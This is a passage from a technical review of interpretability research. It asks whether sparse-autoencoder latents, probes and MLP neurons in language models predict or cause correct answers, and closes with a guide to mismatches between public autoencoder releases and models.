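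The researchers tested one latent on MMLU by appending each of the four option letters to a question in turn and recording the latent's activation on the letter. The option with the highest activation was correct 56.1% of the time, compared with 68.8% for the model's own answers. Three other latents were equally accurate.

The score of 56.1% is far above the 25% expected from guessing, but the post describes the scoring in two ways. In its summary, 56.1% is the share of questions on which the latent was most active on the correct option. Later, it says the researchers turned the task into a yes-or-no judgement of each answer. In that case 56.1% would be a poor result, since labelling every option incorrect would be 75% accurate. The comparison with the model's own score makes sense only under the first description.

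Even then, the latent may not represent correctness. The model processes the question before it reads an option letter, so it can compare the letter with the one it would have chosen. A latent that only registered a match would select the correct option exactly as often as the model does. It could reach 56.1% by following the model's choice on only about four questions in five. Checking whether the latent selects the correct option or the model's answer on questions the model gets wrong would help distinguish correctness from a match.

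The result also did not carry over to TruthfulQA, where the latents were much worse at predicting correct answers. TruthfulQA questions tend to elicit common misconceptions, so this drop would be expected if the latents tracked the answer the model favours, whether or not it is correct. The drop could also occur if the latents depended on the format of MMLU questions.

### Answerability and transfer to other data

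*Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (Heindrich, Torr and colleagues, 2025) studied transfer between data sets more thoroughly, but for answerability rather than correctness. A question is answerable if the model has the information it needs, for example in an accompanying passage, but the model can still misread the passage and answer wrongly. Every question on a well-made exam is answerable, so a perfect answerability feature would have the same value on all of them and an AUROC of 0.5 for predicting correctness.

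The researchers used an instruction-tuned Gemma 2 model and Gemma Scope autoencoders with about 131,000 latents, at layers 20 and 31 of the residual stream. They searched for the best latents on 2,000 questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension data set, half of them unanswerable. For each latent they fitted a slope and an intercept to its value at the last token. They mostly used the value before the autoencoder's threshold sets low values to zero, because many latents are zero after that step and so provide no information.

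On new SQuAD questions, the best latents in layer 31 predicted whether an answer was correct with about 80% accuracy, compared with about 90% for a linear probe on the raw activations. The gap is modest given that the probe has thousands of weights to fit.

Results on other data varied, and neither the latents nor the probe was consistently better. Both the best latents and the probe did well on equations, where the unanswerable items are about a variable with no given value. Some latents matched the probe on another set of passage questions, but the SQuAD latents did badly on yes-or-no questions. On questions about the age of a named person, which require knowledge of who the person is, a few latents did fairly well and the probe did badly.

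Heindrich and colleagues then searched each data set separately for latents, and found one with more than 80% accuracy for each. The data sets on which the SQuAD latents failed therefore did have good latents, but the search on SQuAD had not selected them. Combining up to five latents raised accuracy on SQuAD but did not beat the best single latent on the other data sets. Rewording the prompt in five ways made little difference, which suggests that small changes of wording are a much easier test than a new kind of question.

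A search for correctness features could fail in the same way. Latents that predict correct answers well in chemistry may differ from those that do so in history. Holding out whole subjects for testing can detect this.

### Many latents against many kinds of probe

The broadest comparison, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), covers 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline appeared on the front page. A few tasks involve classifying supplied answers as correct or incorrect. In one, the model reads "Binary fission is an example of which type of production?" followed by "asexual", which is labelled correct.

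Their main experiments used last-token activations from layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, with Gemma Scope autoencoders. For each task, they selected the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes, and trained a sparse logistic regression on them. They compared this with methods that used raw activations, including ordinary logistic regression, nearest neighbours, decision trees and small neural networks.

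Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether autoencoders would help someone who already had the baseline methods, because comparing the best of many autoencoders with a single baseline would have been unfair. For each task, they chose the method with the best AUROC on validation data and recorded its AUROC on separate test data. They did this once with only the baselines and once with the autoencoder probes added.

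With up to 1,024 training examples, an autoencoder probe scored best in validation on 14 of the 113 tasks, but adding these probes slightly lowered the average test score. This can happen because the more methods are compared, the more likely one is to do well in validation by luck.

The researchers had expected autoencoders to help more when data are poor, since a few meaningful latents should be harder to overfit than thousands of raw entries. They tried as few as two training examples, classes as unbalanced as 95 to 5, and random errors in up to half of the labels. Autoencoders did not improve average performance in any of these settings. A study with 1,000 exam questions, 70% correct answers and a few grading mistakes falls well within the range they tested.

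Autoencoder probes also did worse on changed data. One latent represented the English phrase "living room" rather than the idea of a living room. It recognised the phrase in English text with an AUROC of 0.99, but its AUROC fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the text into French.

Using only the last token may disadvantage autoencoders, because a relevant latent could be active earlier. When the researchers took each latent's maximum over the whole text, autoencoder probes beat the baselines on 19.6% of 60 tasks, up from 2.2%. But the baselines still used only the last token. When the baselines could also combine information from several tokens, the autoencoder probes' share of wins fell to 8.7%.

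One experiment, on a data set of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, did favour latents. The majority vote of three language models disagreed with about a quarter of the data set's labels. On those sentences, a single latent agreed with the models more often than a probe on raw activations did. The probe had been trained on the faulty labels, while the latent had been trained without labels. Latents could therefore be useful for exams with errors in the answer key, although ordinary logistic regression also found mislabelled sentences.

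The average over 113 tasks is weak evidence about correctness, since most of the tasks are about topics, names or style. Still, correctness is unlikely to be an exception. A latent's activation is a function of the raw activations, so it can't contain information that they lack. An autoencoder can only make that information easier to use, and it rarely did so in these experiments.

### HalluSAE

In *HalluSAE*, a more recent study, Chen, Fan and colleagues (2026) report the opposite result for factual errors. Their detector for hallucinations (fluent but false statements) uses 100 latents and beats several methods based on raw activations. They used Gemma-2-9B and Gemma Scope autoencoders for the residual stream after each layer.

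The method has three steps. It first calculates how far the latent activations for an answer lie from the average for true answers:

E = ‖f − μ_true‖²

Here f is the list of latent activations at one layer, and μ_true is its average over true answers. Chen and colleagues call E the potential energy. The gap in E between false and true answers was close to zero up to layer 22, grew about twentyfold between layers 23 and 35, and then levelled off. They interpret this as a phase transition in which the model shifts from truth to error. Larger activations may also contribute to the growth, because E is a squared distance and activations can get larger as each layer adds to the residual stream.

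The second step ranks the latents in layers 23 to 35 by how much they favour the wrong answer over the right one:

C_i = f_i d_i · (u_wrong − u_correct)

In this formula, d_i is the latent's decoder direction, and the two u's are the unembedding vectors of the wrong and the correct answer token. The score measures a latent's direct effect on the difference between the two logits. The method keeps the 100 latents with the largest average effect in the training data. In the third step, a sparse logistic regression predicts from these latents whether an answer is false. Only the second step requires the correct answer, so the finished detector works without an answer key.

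The researchers trained the detector on HaluEval and tested it on 360 other HaluEval items and, without further training, on 4,000 items from TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. GPT-4o and a human reviewer had checked the labels. The table gives the AUROC for four of the nine methods compared.

| Method | What it uses | HaluEval | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalluSAE | 100 latents from layers 23 to 35 | 0.929 | 0.804 |
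| HaloScope | A small neural network on raw activations from six layers | 0.844 | 0.789 |
| SAPLMA | A linear probe on raw activations from layer 35 | 0.791 | 0.643 |
| Semantic entropy | Agreement in meaning among ten sampled answers | 0.628 | 0.719 |

The advantage over HaloScope is clear on HaluEval but only 0.015 on TriviaQA, so much of it disappears on new data.

The comparison also omits the most informative baseline, a regularised linear probe on the raw activations of the same 13 layers. HalluSAE may do better because it uses more layers, or more suitable ones, rather than because it uses latents. SAPLMA uses only layer 35 of 42, whereas Aiersilan's probes usually worked best nearer the middle of the network. Kantamneni and colleagues' autoencoders looked better until the baselines improved, so this possibility should be taken seriously.

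The choice of latents matters more to the method's performance than the search for a phase transition. Selecting 420 latents from all 42 layers gave AUROCs of 0.91 on HaluEval and 0.79 on TriviaQA, almost the same as the full method. Replacing the full method's 100 selected latents with random ones from the same layers lowered the scores to 0.76 and 0.68. Elsewhere, the paper gives 0.71 and 0.64 for random latents from these layers, and its accuracy on HaluEval is 82.8% in one table and 85.6% in another, so small differences between its results mean little.

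The latents that Chen and colleagues examined more closely look like detectors of particular mistakes. One was active when the model gave 1993 as the year regardless of the question. Another was active when the model confused Tesla with Edison or Newton with Einstein. For each of the four latents in their table, at least nine of the ten examples that activated it most were false, but the researchers had chosen the latents for that property. A collection of such latents can predict errors on similar questions even if none of them represents incorrectness in general. When Nourbakhsh and colleagues adapted the method to other models and multiple-choice questions, 95.5% of the features that the classifier used failed their screen for artefacts such as format and topic.

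### Detecting correctness or explaining it

Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave autoencoders a lower priority partly because of results like those of Kantamneni and colleagues. Peng and colleagues object that these results concern only concepts that researchers specify in advance, whereas they recommend autoencoders for unknown concepts.

Their main example is a study by Movva and colleagues, who trained an autoencoder on numerical representations of texts, selected latents that predicted an outcome, and had a language model describe them. The descriptions served as hypotheses, for instance about what makes people click on a headline. More of these hypotheses were statistically significant than those from topic models or from asking a language model directly, and human raters found them more helpful.

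A probe on raw activations detects right answers better than latents do, but latents may still help to find out what the questions that the model gets right have in common. Tjuatja and Neubig, whom Peng and colleagues cite, similarly used latents to compare two versions of the OLMo2 model and found that the larger one was better at reproducing archaic spellings.

Kantamneni and colleagues are less convinced that discovery requires autoencoders. In a set of texts by people and by ChatGPT, they noticed that the best latent responded mainly to punctuation, and found that the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop. They then ran an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text, looked at where it was most active and reached the same conclusion. They concede that a probe yields one direction, which may blend several properties, while latents can separate them. That separation is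 an advantage when studying correct answers, because topic, confidence and format may all contribute to the same probe.

Peng and colleagues also point out that a discovered concept can be checked without using the latent. Suppose a latent associated with wrong answers seems to respond to questions that contain a negation, such as "Which of these is not a mammal?" Researchers can read the questions, label the ones that contain a negation, and compare the model's accuracy on questions with and without one. The result would be the same even if the latent missed half of the negations. This check works only for properties that a reader can see in the text. If a latent seems to stand for "the model recalls this fact", nobody can label the questions for it, so the evidence has to come from how well the latent predicts correct answers and from experiments that change the latent.

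### Untested combinations

No published study seems to have tested whether NMF or semi-NMF features predict correct answers. The closest work concerns topics, such as Harry Potter or the days of the week. Correct and incorrect answers probably differ more subtly than topics do, and a factorisation with only 100 features may leave that difference in the reconstruction error. A test would have to compare how well the coefficients predict correctness with how well a probe on the same hidden activations and the model's confidence each do.

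It is also unclear how the results from the residual stream would change in a single MLP layer. The signal could be weaker there, since other layers may have contributed most of it. It could also be stronger, because the rest of the residual stream might add unrelated variation. Suppose that activations for right and wrong answers differ by 1 on average along some direction in an MLP output, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each group. If the values follow a normal distribution, the AUROC is 0.92. If the rest of the residual stream adds unrelated variation along this direction with a standard deviation of 2, the AUROC falls to 0.63. A probe could avoid some of this noise by using other directions, but a single latent has only one encoder vector, which can't be adjusted to the task.

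## Whether the selected features cause correct answers

A feature can predict correct answers without influencing them. For example, a chemistry latent may correlate with correct answers, but amplifying it won't supply a fact that the model lacks.

Guo and colleagues give a simple example in which two activations always have the same value and the model's output depends only on the second. A regression on the first activation predicts the output perfectly, yet changing that activation alone doesn't change the output. Recorded data can't show which one the output depends on, because the two never differ. More generally, if an edit moves the activations in a direction in which they don't vary naturally, the data can't determine whether the edit will raise the output, lower it or leave it unchanged.

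They also show the problem in a real model. Gemma-2-9B assigns a probability of 0.349 to "Turkish" as the continuation of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Zeroing the latent that a statistical method ranked first for this task hardly changed the probability, while zeroing the latent ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. The researchers picked this example afterwards as an illustration, so it isn't evidence of how common such cases are.

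The gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to small changes in the activations, gives a better prediction. If the log-probability of the answer rises by 0.02 for each unit of movement along a latent's direction, and ablation moves the activations back by 5 units, the predicted change is −0.1. Guo and colleagues compared gradient predictions with predictions from regression slopes on four models. Among single-latent ablations that had any effect, the gradient predicted the correct sign in 91% to 97% of cases, while the slopes did so in 17% to 35%.

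The figure for the slopes is below 50% partly because the regression used only the last token. For many latents that were active only on earlier tokens, the regression predicted no change, which counted as a mistake. The gradient's predictions were also far off for most latents when the researchers steered with five times a latent's highest observed activation. Using the gradient to choose which latents to test still takes little compute.

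### Three tests of influence

Direct logit attribution calculates what a feature adds to the answer margin, the logit of the correct option minus that of the strongest wrong one:

contribution = a × d · (u_correct − u_wrong)

This is the negative of the score HalluSAE uses to rank latents. Here a is the feature's activation, d is its direction (for an MLP neuron, the neuron's output vector), and u is an option's unembedding vector. If a is 4, d · u_correct is 0.3 and d · u_wrong is 0.1, the feature adds 0.8 to the margin.

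This test doesn't require running an edited model, but it leaves out what later layers do with the feature. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu note in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) that the test becomes less reliable further from the end of the model. A feature can also influence answers without favouring the same tokens every time. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) makes this point about latents that seem to represent an operation rather than content.

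Ablation tests whether the model depends on the feature. It can miss features that matter, and *Many Are My Names* (2026) gives two reasons: other latents may carry the same information, and the model may be able to read it from other tokens.

Ablating several latents together may damage the model more generally. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) studied three latents that each seemed replaceable. Suppressing all three made the model produce placeholder text even on unrelated tasks.

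Steering tests whether increasing a feature's activation is enough to change the answer. It can reveal effects that the feature's description doesn't suggest. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen steered with latents that activated most strongly on disclaimers about being an AI. Qwen3-1.7B switched to a contemplative tone, and Gemma-2-2B started to write as "we". But steering can push the activations into a state that never occurs in normal use, so a large effect may be weak evidence of how the model usually works.

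### What to put in place of a removed feature

Ablation requires a replacement value. As Li and Subramani point out, there is no reason to expect zero to be neutral for the model. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) compares several alternatives:

| Ablation | Replacement value |
|---|---|
| Zero | 0 |
| Mean | The average over many texts |
| Resample | The value on another text |
| Counterfactual | The value on a matched prompt with a different answer |
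| Optimal | The constant that harms the model's predictions least |

Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 on average and 3.5 on the current question. Zero ablation lowers it by 3.5, while mean ablation lowers it by 0.5. If later layers rely on the constant part of the activation, the average of 3, zero ablation will do much more damage, although that part can't help tell one question from another.

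The two methods give similar results when the average activation is close to zero. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared how much each method reduced accuracy on grammar tests. The correlation between the two methods' reductions was at least 0.988 in five models, including Llama, but 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2, whose average activations often differ clearly from zero.

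Ahmad and colleagues express every ablation as a dose. They gave models pairs of statements that differed in one fact, so that one was true and the other false. If a neuron's activation is a on the current statement and a′ on its partner, replacing it with v gives the dose

λ = 2(m − v) / (a′ − a), where m = (a + a′)/2

The dose is 1 if the activation stays the same, 0 if it is halfway between its values on the two statements, and −1 if it takes the partner's value. Suppose the activation is 5 on the true statement and 1 on the false one. Setting it to zero on the true statement gives a dose of −1.5. This pushes the neuron further towards "false" than the false statement does, rather than only removing the information that the statement is true.

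Opposition from later components may explain why models sometimes seem to repair themselves after an ablation. Suppose one neuron adds 4 to the answer margin and a later neuron responds by subtracting 2. Removing the first neuron also removes the later neuron's response, so the margin falls by only 2. Of 81 later components that the main neurons could influence, 68 changed roughly in proportion to the dose, and 52 of these worked against the main neurons. Ablation can therefore understate how much a neuron contributes, even if no backup component becomes active.

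The choice between zero and mean ablation matters less for most latents than for neurons. A sparse latent is inactive on most tokens, so its usual value is zero and its mean is close to zero. For neurons, and for latents that are active on most tokens, both ablations are worth running.

### The multiple-choice audit

Nourbakhsh and colleagues tested whether latents that predict wrong answers also influence which answer the model chooses. They used the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 models with 1 billion and 4 billion parameters, and Gemma Scope 2 autoencoders for two layers of each model's residual stream. The questions came from eight data sets, including MMLU, TruthfulQA, and sets of science and medical questions. Averaged across the data sets, the smaller model got 43.8% right and the larger one 58.6%.

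Sparse logistic regressions on up to 1,000 latents at the last token of the prompt distinguished wrong from correct answers with an average AUROC of 0.715. The average was 0.662 for latents on the options and 0.569 for latents on the question's tokens. The last-token latents explained more of the variation in the model's uncertainty (median R² of 0.285) than in the answer margin (0.117), so they probably reflect confidence in part.

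The researchers then screened out latents that might reflect artefacts. Each latent received four scores, which measured how strongly its activation depended on

- the letter of the correct option
- the wording of the prompt
- the order of the options
- the topic, length and other properties of the text.

They converted each score to a percentile among the latents in the same setting and took the highest of the four percentiles as the latent's artefact risk. To pass, a latent's risk had to be 0.80 or lower in every setting that contributed to its selection. The latent also had to be active often enough and to predict errors in at least two data sets. Of 81,304 candidates, 2,205 passed. The researchers kept the best 300 and used direct logit attribution to narrow them down to 55.

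This screen is strict and may remove the wrong latents. The scores are relative, so a fifth of the latents are above the 80th percentile on each score even if none depends much on artefacts. The score for option order is also high for any latent whose activation changes when the options move, and a genuine correctness feature's activation should change whenever the new order turns a right answer into a wrong one.

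For the causal test, the researchers edited one latent at a time on up to ten test prompts where it was most active. They set the latent to zero or to its average, or raised it by one, two or four standard deviations. For comparison, they did the same with randomly chosen latents that were active on the test prompts. The table shows the results for edits on the question or option tokens.

| Outcome | Selected latents | Random latents | Difference (95% interval) |
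|---|---|---|---|
| Average size of the change in answer margin | 0.187 | 0.146 | 0.041 (0.014 to 0.067) |
| Wrong answers corrected | 0.189% | 0.058% | 0.132 points (0.024 to 0.257) |
| Right answers broken | 0.158% | 0.089% | 0.069 points (−0.055 to 0.191) |

Editing the selected latents corrected wrong answers about three times as often as editing random ones, but both rates were tiny. About 41,000 edits to the selected latents corrected 35 wrong answers and made 36 correct answers wrong.

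Even the threefold advantage is uncertain. Each combination of latent and prompt was tested with five different edits, and the selected latents' 35 corrections came from only 14 combinations, while the random latents' eight came from eight. If we count each combination once, the selected latents corrected about 0.38% of the wrong answers and the random ones about 0.29%.

The effect on the margin is also less clear than it looks. After the researchers adjusted for edit size and other differences, the selected latents changed the margin more than random ones only when the edits were on the options. At the last token of the prompt, where latents had predicted errors better than on the question or the options, the selected latents changed the margin less than random ones (0.154 against 0.237).

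If a latent caused errors, changing it in one direction should consistently make the correct answer more likely, but this didn't happen. Stronger steering had larger effects on average, but the effect grew steadily with strength in only 51.8% of cases. Across reworded prompts and reordered options, the selected latents were not clearly more consistent in the direction of their effects than random ones.

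The researchers ran the same edits on their adapted version of HalluSAE, in which 95.5% of the latents had failed the artefact screen. This version predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.775, but 100 random latents reached 0.761.

Editing one of HalluSAE's latents at the last token changed the logit margin by 1.76 on average, more than seven times as much as editing a random latent. But these edits corrected 0.33% of wrong answers, compared with 0.35% for random latents. The two groups were very different to begin with, as the typical HalluSAE latent was active on 58% of prompts and the typical random one on 0.13%. Still, the comparison shows that a feature can predict errors and change the logits a lot without being useful for correcting errors.

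### Editing groups of features

Single latents may have small effects because many of them contribute to the same answer. *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* tested this on multiple-choice questions. Removing any one of 300 latents associated with correctness hardly changed a model's accuracy or calibration. Steering with the best 50 to 300 latents together didn't help, and using the top 128 lowered accuracy by 0.12 percentage points.

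A probe on the raw activations did much better. It raised the accuracy of Mistral-7B-Instruct from 61.4% to 74.9% on RACE, a set of reading-comprehension questions, and from 61.3% to 64.2% on MMLU. However, it did this by correcting the model's answer probabilities, without changing its activations. The probe uses the activations on each option to estimate how far the model's probability for that option is too low or too high, and the probability is adjusted by that amount. If the model gives an option a probability of 0.3 and the probe's estimate is +0.2, the option gets 0.5 before rescaling. This is good evidence that the activations contain information about correctness that the model doesn't fully use, but not that the probe's direction causes the model's own answers.

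Steering can also make answers worse. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) amplified three latents associated with reasoning in Gemma-3-12B-Instruct, one at a time. Accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, fell from 37.9% to between 13.6% and 33.3%, depending on the latent. On AIME, a mathematics competition, one latent left accuracy at 26.7% and the other two lowered it to 20% and 10%. The paper treats this as a small supplementary test, since a latent could represent reasoning without improving it when amplified.

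The evidence from MLP neurons is more positive. *H-Neurons* (2025) used a sparse linear classifier to find neurons that signal hallucinations, and then changed their activations. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) repeated the tests and confirmed that suppressing these neurons as a group changes accuracy more than suppressing random ones. But the classifier seemed to select a few neurons from larger groups of correlated ones, and it selected no neuron on all three question sets. The selected neurons therefore influence answers, but others may too, and the selected ones don't seem to represent correctness on every kind of question.

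### Fixing and breaking code

Tahimic and Cheng looked for features of correct code in Gemma-2-2B, using 1,000 basic Python problems. They counted a program as correct if it passed all three tests for its problem. They used half of the problems to select latents, a tenth to choose thresholds and steering strengths, and the rest for the experiments.

The best latent for predicting wrong code had an F1 of 0.821, which is no better than labelling every program as wrong. The steering experiment used a different latent, the one whose firing frequency most favoured correct programs. The share of programs it fired on was 22 percentage points higher for correct programs than for incorrect ones. Adding its direction to the residual stream fixed 4.04% of the wrong programs but broke 14.66% of the correct ones. Out of 1,000 programs with a pass rate of 29.9%, this would fix about 28 and break about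 44, lowering the pass rate to 28.3%.

They suggest steering only when the error-predicting latent flags a program. But it flags almost every program, so selective steering would hardly differ from steering every time.

Steering also increased attention to the test cases in the prompt by 14.6 percentage points. Tahimic and Cheng conclude that successful code generation depends on attending to the tests, but this is hard to infer from an intervention that broke more programs than it fixed.

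The removal test produced the most striking result. The researchers changed the model's weights so that no layer could write in the steering latent's direction, d. If a layer would normally add the vector o to the residual stream, the edited model adds

o − (o · d) d

For example, if d = (0.6, 0.8) and o = (2, 1), then o · d is 2 and the layer adds (0.8, −0.6), which is at right angles to d. Removing the direction d broke 83.6% of the programs that had been correct, compared with 19.0% for the direction of a control latent.

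The direction clearly affects the model's output, but it probably doesn't represent correctness in particular. Without it, the model wrote comments or nothing where it had previously written working code. If the direction represented correctness, we would expect the model to keep writing code but make more mistakes. Tahimic and Cheng conclude that the direction is necessary for generating code. The tokens it promotes most directly are also mainly spaces, tabs and comment markers, although steering did improve the logic of some of the programs it fixed.

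The control is weak. It was a single latent from layer 1, while the steering latent came from layer 16, so the two may differ in many ways besides their link to correctness. A better comparison would use many latents from layer 16 that are active on code about as often as the steering latent. It would also help to count how many of the broken programs still run and to check whether the edited model can do other tasks.

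In a companion experiment, removing the control direction fixed 5.5% of the wrong programs, while removing a latent associated with incorrect code fixed only 2.2%. Some wrong programs evidently become correct whenever the model is disturbed, so a small number of repairs doesn't show that an edit targeted the cause of the errors.

### Neurons that promote arithmetic answers

The causal evidence is much stronger for features that promote particular answers. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how Llama 3 8B and three other models complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They used only numbers that the model represents as a single token, which in Llama means numbers up to 1,000.

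They first tested each neuron by replacing its activation with its value on a different problem, such as "21 + 17 =", and measuring how much this lowered the probability of the original answer and raised that of the other problem's answer. Few neurons had a large effect. Keeping about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each MLP layer from the middle of the model onwards, and replacing the others in these layers with their averages, preserved most of the model's behaviour.

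Many of these neurons follow simple rules, which the researchers call heuristics. One neuron in layer 24 is active on subtraction problems whose result is between 150 and 180, and its output vector raises the logits of numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to even numbers or to particular remainders. The researchers could assign 91% of the important neurons to at least one heuristic.

Several rules can together pick out an answer that none of them identifies alone. Suppose four neurons each add 1 to the logits of a different group of numbers: those from 150 to 180, those from 140 to 165, the even numbers, and the numbers that end in 8. The correct answer, 158, is in all four groups, so its logit rises by 4. The logits of 148 and 178 rise by only 3, because each number is in just one of the two ranges.

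To test whether the neurons cause correct answers, Nikankin and colleagues set all neurons for one heuristic to zero. On problems to which the heuristic applied, accuracy fell from about 95% by an average of 29 percentage points. It fell less on other problems. In a second experiment, they removed neurons from the heuristics that applied to each problem. Accuracy dropped far more than when they removed the same number of neurons from unrelated heuristics. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero.

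The second experiment is convincing because the rules predict in advance which problems each ablation will harm. General damage to the model can't easily explain this pattern. Replacing activations with zero could exaggerate the effects, but this is probably a minor problem in Llama if its average activations are close to zero here too.

### Why content is easier to confirm than correctness

The arithmetic neurons promote specific content, so their effects are easy to predict. The neuron for results between 150 and 180 should raise the same 31 logits whenever it is active. A general correctness feature has no fixed set of tokens to promote, because the correct answer differs between questions.

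On a multiple-choice exam, adding a fixed direction can't directly improve the answer margin in both orders of a pair of options. Suppose steering adds s_A directly to the logit of A and s_B to the logit of B. If A is correct and B is the strongest wrong option, the margin changes by s_A − s_B. If we swap the two options, it changes by s_B − s_A, so the average change is zero. To help in both orders, a correctness feature would have to act through later layers that combine it with information about the options. If these layers only strengthened the option the model already favoured, steering would make right answers more secure and wrong ones harder to correct.

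Good controls are also easier to find for content features than for correctness features. Researchers can compare subtraction problems with results inside and outside a certain range, and expect an effect only on the first group. Correctness applies to every question, so there is no similar group that a correctness feature should leave unaffected. A fall in accuracy is weak evidence by itself, because almost any serious damage to a model causes one. Corrected answers are better evidence, but only if they clearly outnumber the correct answers that the same edit makes wrong.

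A neuron that helps Llama-3-8B-Instruct judge statements illustrates the difference between content and correctness. This MLP neuron, in layer 18, promotes words such as "true" and "yes" and suppresses "false". Ahmad and colleagues asked the model whether statements were true or false. When they swapped the neuron's activations between a true statement and its false partner, the combined answer margin on the two statements fell by 53%, from 7.78 to 3.67. The swap reverses the neuron's contribution instead of removing it, so if the effects add up, the neuron accounts for about 26% of the margin, which is still a lot for a single neuron.

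But this neuron represents the answer "true", not the correctness of the model's answer. On a false statement, a high activation would push the model towards "true", which is the wrong answer. If half of the statements are true and the model judges both kinds equally well, the neuron's activation may not correlate with correctness at all, even though it helps to cause correct answers.

A search for answer-correlated features could miss the arithmetic neurons for the same reason. The neuron for results between 150 and 180 is active on problems in that range whether or not the model solves them. Nikankin and colleagues found that, on average, more heuristic neurons applied to the problems the model got wrong than to those it got right, but their total contribution to the logit of the correct answer was slightly lower. Whether the model was right depended partly on the sum of many small contributions,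 so there may be no separate feature for correctness in this task.

The failed interventions don't rule out such a feature elsewhere. The multiple-choice audit edited one latent at a time in two small models, so it could have missed a correctness signal spread over many latents. Such a signal could also be in a part of the activations that the autoencoders don't reconstruct.

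## When a public sparse autoencoder does not match the model

A sparse autoencoder's (SAE's) reconstructions can be less accurate when the activations differ from those it was trained on. This is a common problem because training SAEs takes a lot of compute, so many researchers download a release instead. A release is a set of SAEs that someone else has trained, each for one model, layer and activation site, and it may not include the one a researcher needs. For example, someone who wants to know why Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gets some exam questions right may find SAEs only for the base model, which has not been trained to follow instructions.

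### Mismatches that raise no error

An autoencoder and a study can differ in seven ways:

| What has to match | Example of a mismatch | Does the code stop with an error? |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Autoencoder for Llama 3, activations from Llama 3.1 | Only if the widths differ |
| Base or instruction-tuned | Base autoencoder, chat model | No |
| Layer | Layer 15 counted from 0 in one place and from 1 in another | No |
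| Reading site | MLP output autoencoder, residual stream activations | Only if the widths differ |
| Activation scaling | Activations rescaled twice, or not at all | No |
| Prompt format | Autoencoder trained on plain text, prompts with chat markers | No |
| Training text | Autoencoder trained on web pages, prompts from a chemistry exam | No |

The code stops only if the activation vector has the wrong number of entries. In Llama-3.1-8B, this happens if one feeds the 14,336 hidden activations into an autoencoder for the MLP output, which expects 4,096 entries. The residual stream also has 4,096 entries, so the same autoencoder runs on it and returns a plausible-looking list of active latents. An autoencoder for another company's model can also run without an error. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), which describes a set of autoencoders for Alibaba's Qwen models, reports that the residual stream of Qwen3-8B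 has 4,096 entries as well.

Layer numbers are easy to get wrong by one. Llama Scope and Gemma Scope 2 count from 0, so their layer 15 is the sixteenth layer, while the overview of Qwen-Scope counts from 1. The mistake is hard to notice because the residual stream changes gradually from layer to layer, so an autoencoder for the neighbouring layer may still reconstruct it fairly well.

Two studies can also use the same name for different sites. Gemma 3 models apply an RMSNorm to the MLP's output before adding it to the residual stream. This step divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries and multiplies each entry by a learned weight. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) trained the *Gemma Scope 2* MLP autoencoders on the vector after this step. A vector recorded before this step has the right number of entries, but it has a different magnitude and, because of the learned weights,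 a different direction.

Activations at the wrong scale cause similar trouble. In *Llama Scope*, He, Shu and colleagues (2024) multiplied the activations at each site by a constant that made their average length √4,096 = 64. After training, they adjusted the autoencoders' weights so that users can feed in the original activations. Rescaling those activations first would produce wrong latent activations. Suppose the dot product of a latent's encoder vector with the activations is 3 and the latent's bias is −2, so its activation is 1. If the activations fed in are half as long as they should be, the dot product is 1.5 and the latent is inactive.

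With other releases, the user must rescale the activations. OpenAI's autoencoders for GPT-2 take layer-normalised activations as input, so Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) trained their own for *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*.

### What the public releases cover

Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) released Gemma Scope, which includes sparse autoencoders for the MLP output of every layer in the base versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. It includes far fewer for instruction-tuned models. AlphaNeural's *gemma scope*, a copy of the release's model card, lists only layers 9, 20 and 31 of the instruction-tuned 9B model. Heindrich and colleagues used two of these layers in their study of answerability.

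Gemma Scope 2 fills this gap for the Gemma 3 models, which have 270 million to 27 billion parameters. It includes autoencoders and transcoders for every layer of both the base and instruction-tuned models. McDougall and colleagues made the versions for the instruction-tuned models by continuing to train the base autoencoders on conversations in which Gemma models answered user prompts from two public data sets. For four layers of each model, they also trained one configuration with several random seeds, so researchers can check whether a latent associated with correct answers recurs in another training run, which the original Gemma Scope did not allow.

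Llama Scope contains 256 autoencoders for the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, one for each combination of 32 layers, four sites and two sizes (about 32,000 or 131,000 latents). Two of the sites involve the MLP, one with autoencoders for its output and the other with transcoders. *Qwen-Scope* covers only the residual streams of seven Qwen models. It uses the instruction-tuned version only for Qwen3.5-27B.

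*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* describes a set of sparse autoencoders for instruction-tuned Qwen3 models, including some for MLP outputs, but the weights were not yet available when the paper appeared. The paper calls the activations used for these "MLP outputs" in its abstract and "post-MLP residual" in its description of the training, so users would have to test which they are. In the 4B model, the MLP autoencoders for the middle layers explained notably less variance than those for the residual stream and the attention output.

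| Release | Models | MLP sites | Instruction-tuned versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 2B and 9B, three layers of 27B | Output, plus some transcoders | Three layers of 9B |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3, 270M to 27B | Output and transcoders | All models |
| Llama Scope | Llama-3.1-8B | Output and transcoders | None |
| Qwen-Scope | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models | None | Qwen3.5-27B |
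| Qwen3-Instruct SAE | Qwen3 1.7B and 4B, some layers of 8B | Output (1.7B and 4B) | All models |

None of these releases has autoencoders for the MLP hidden activations.

### Base autoencoders on chat models

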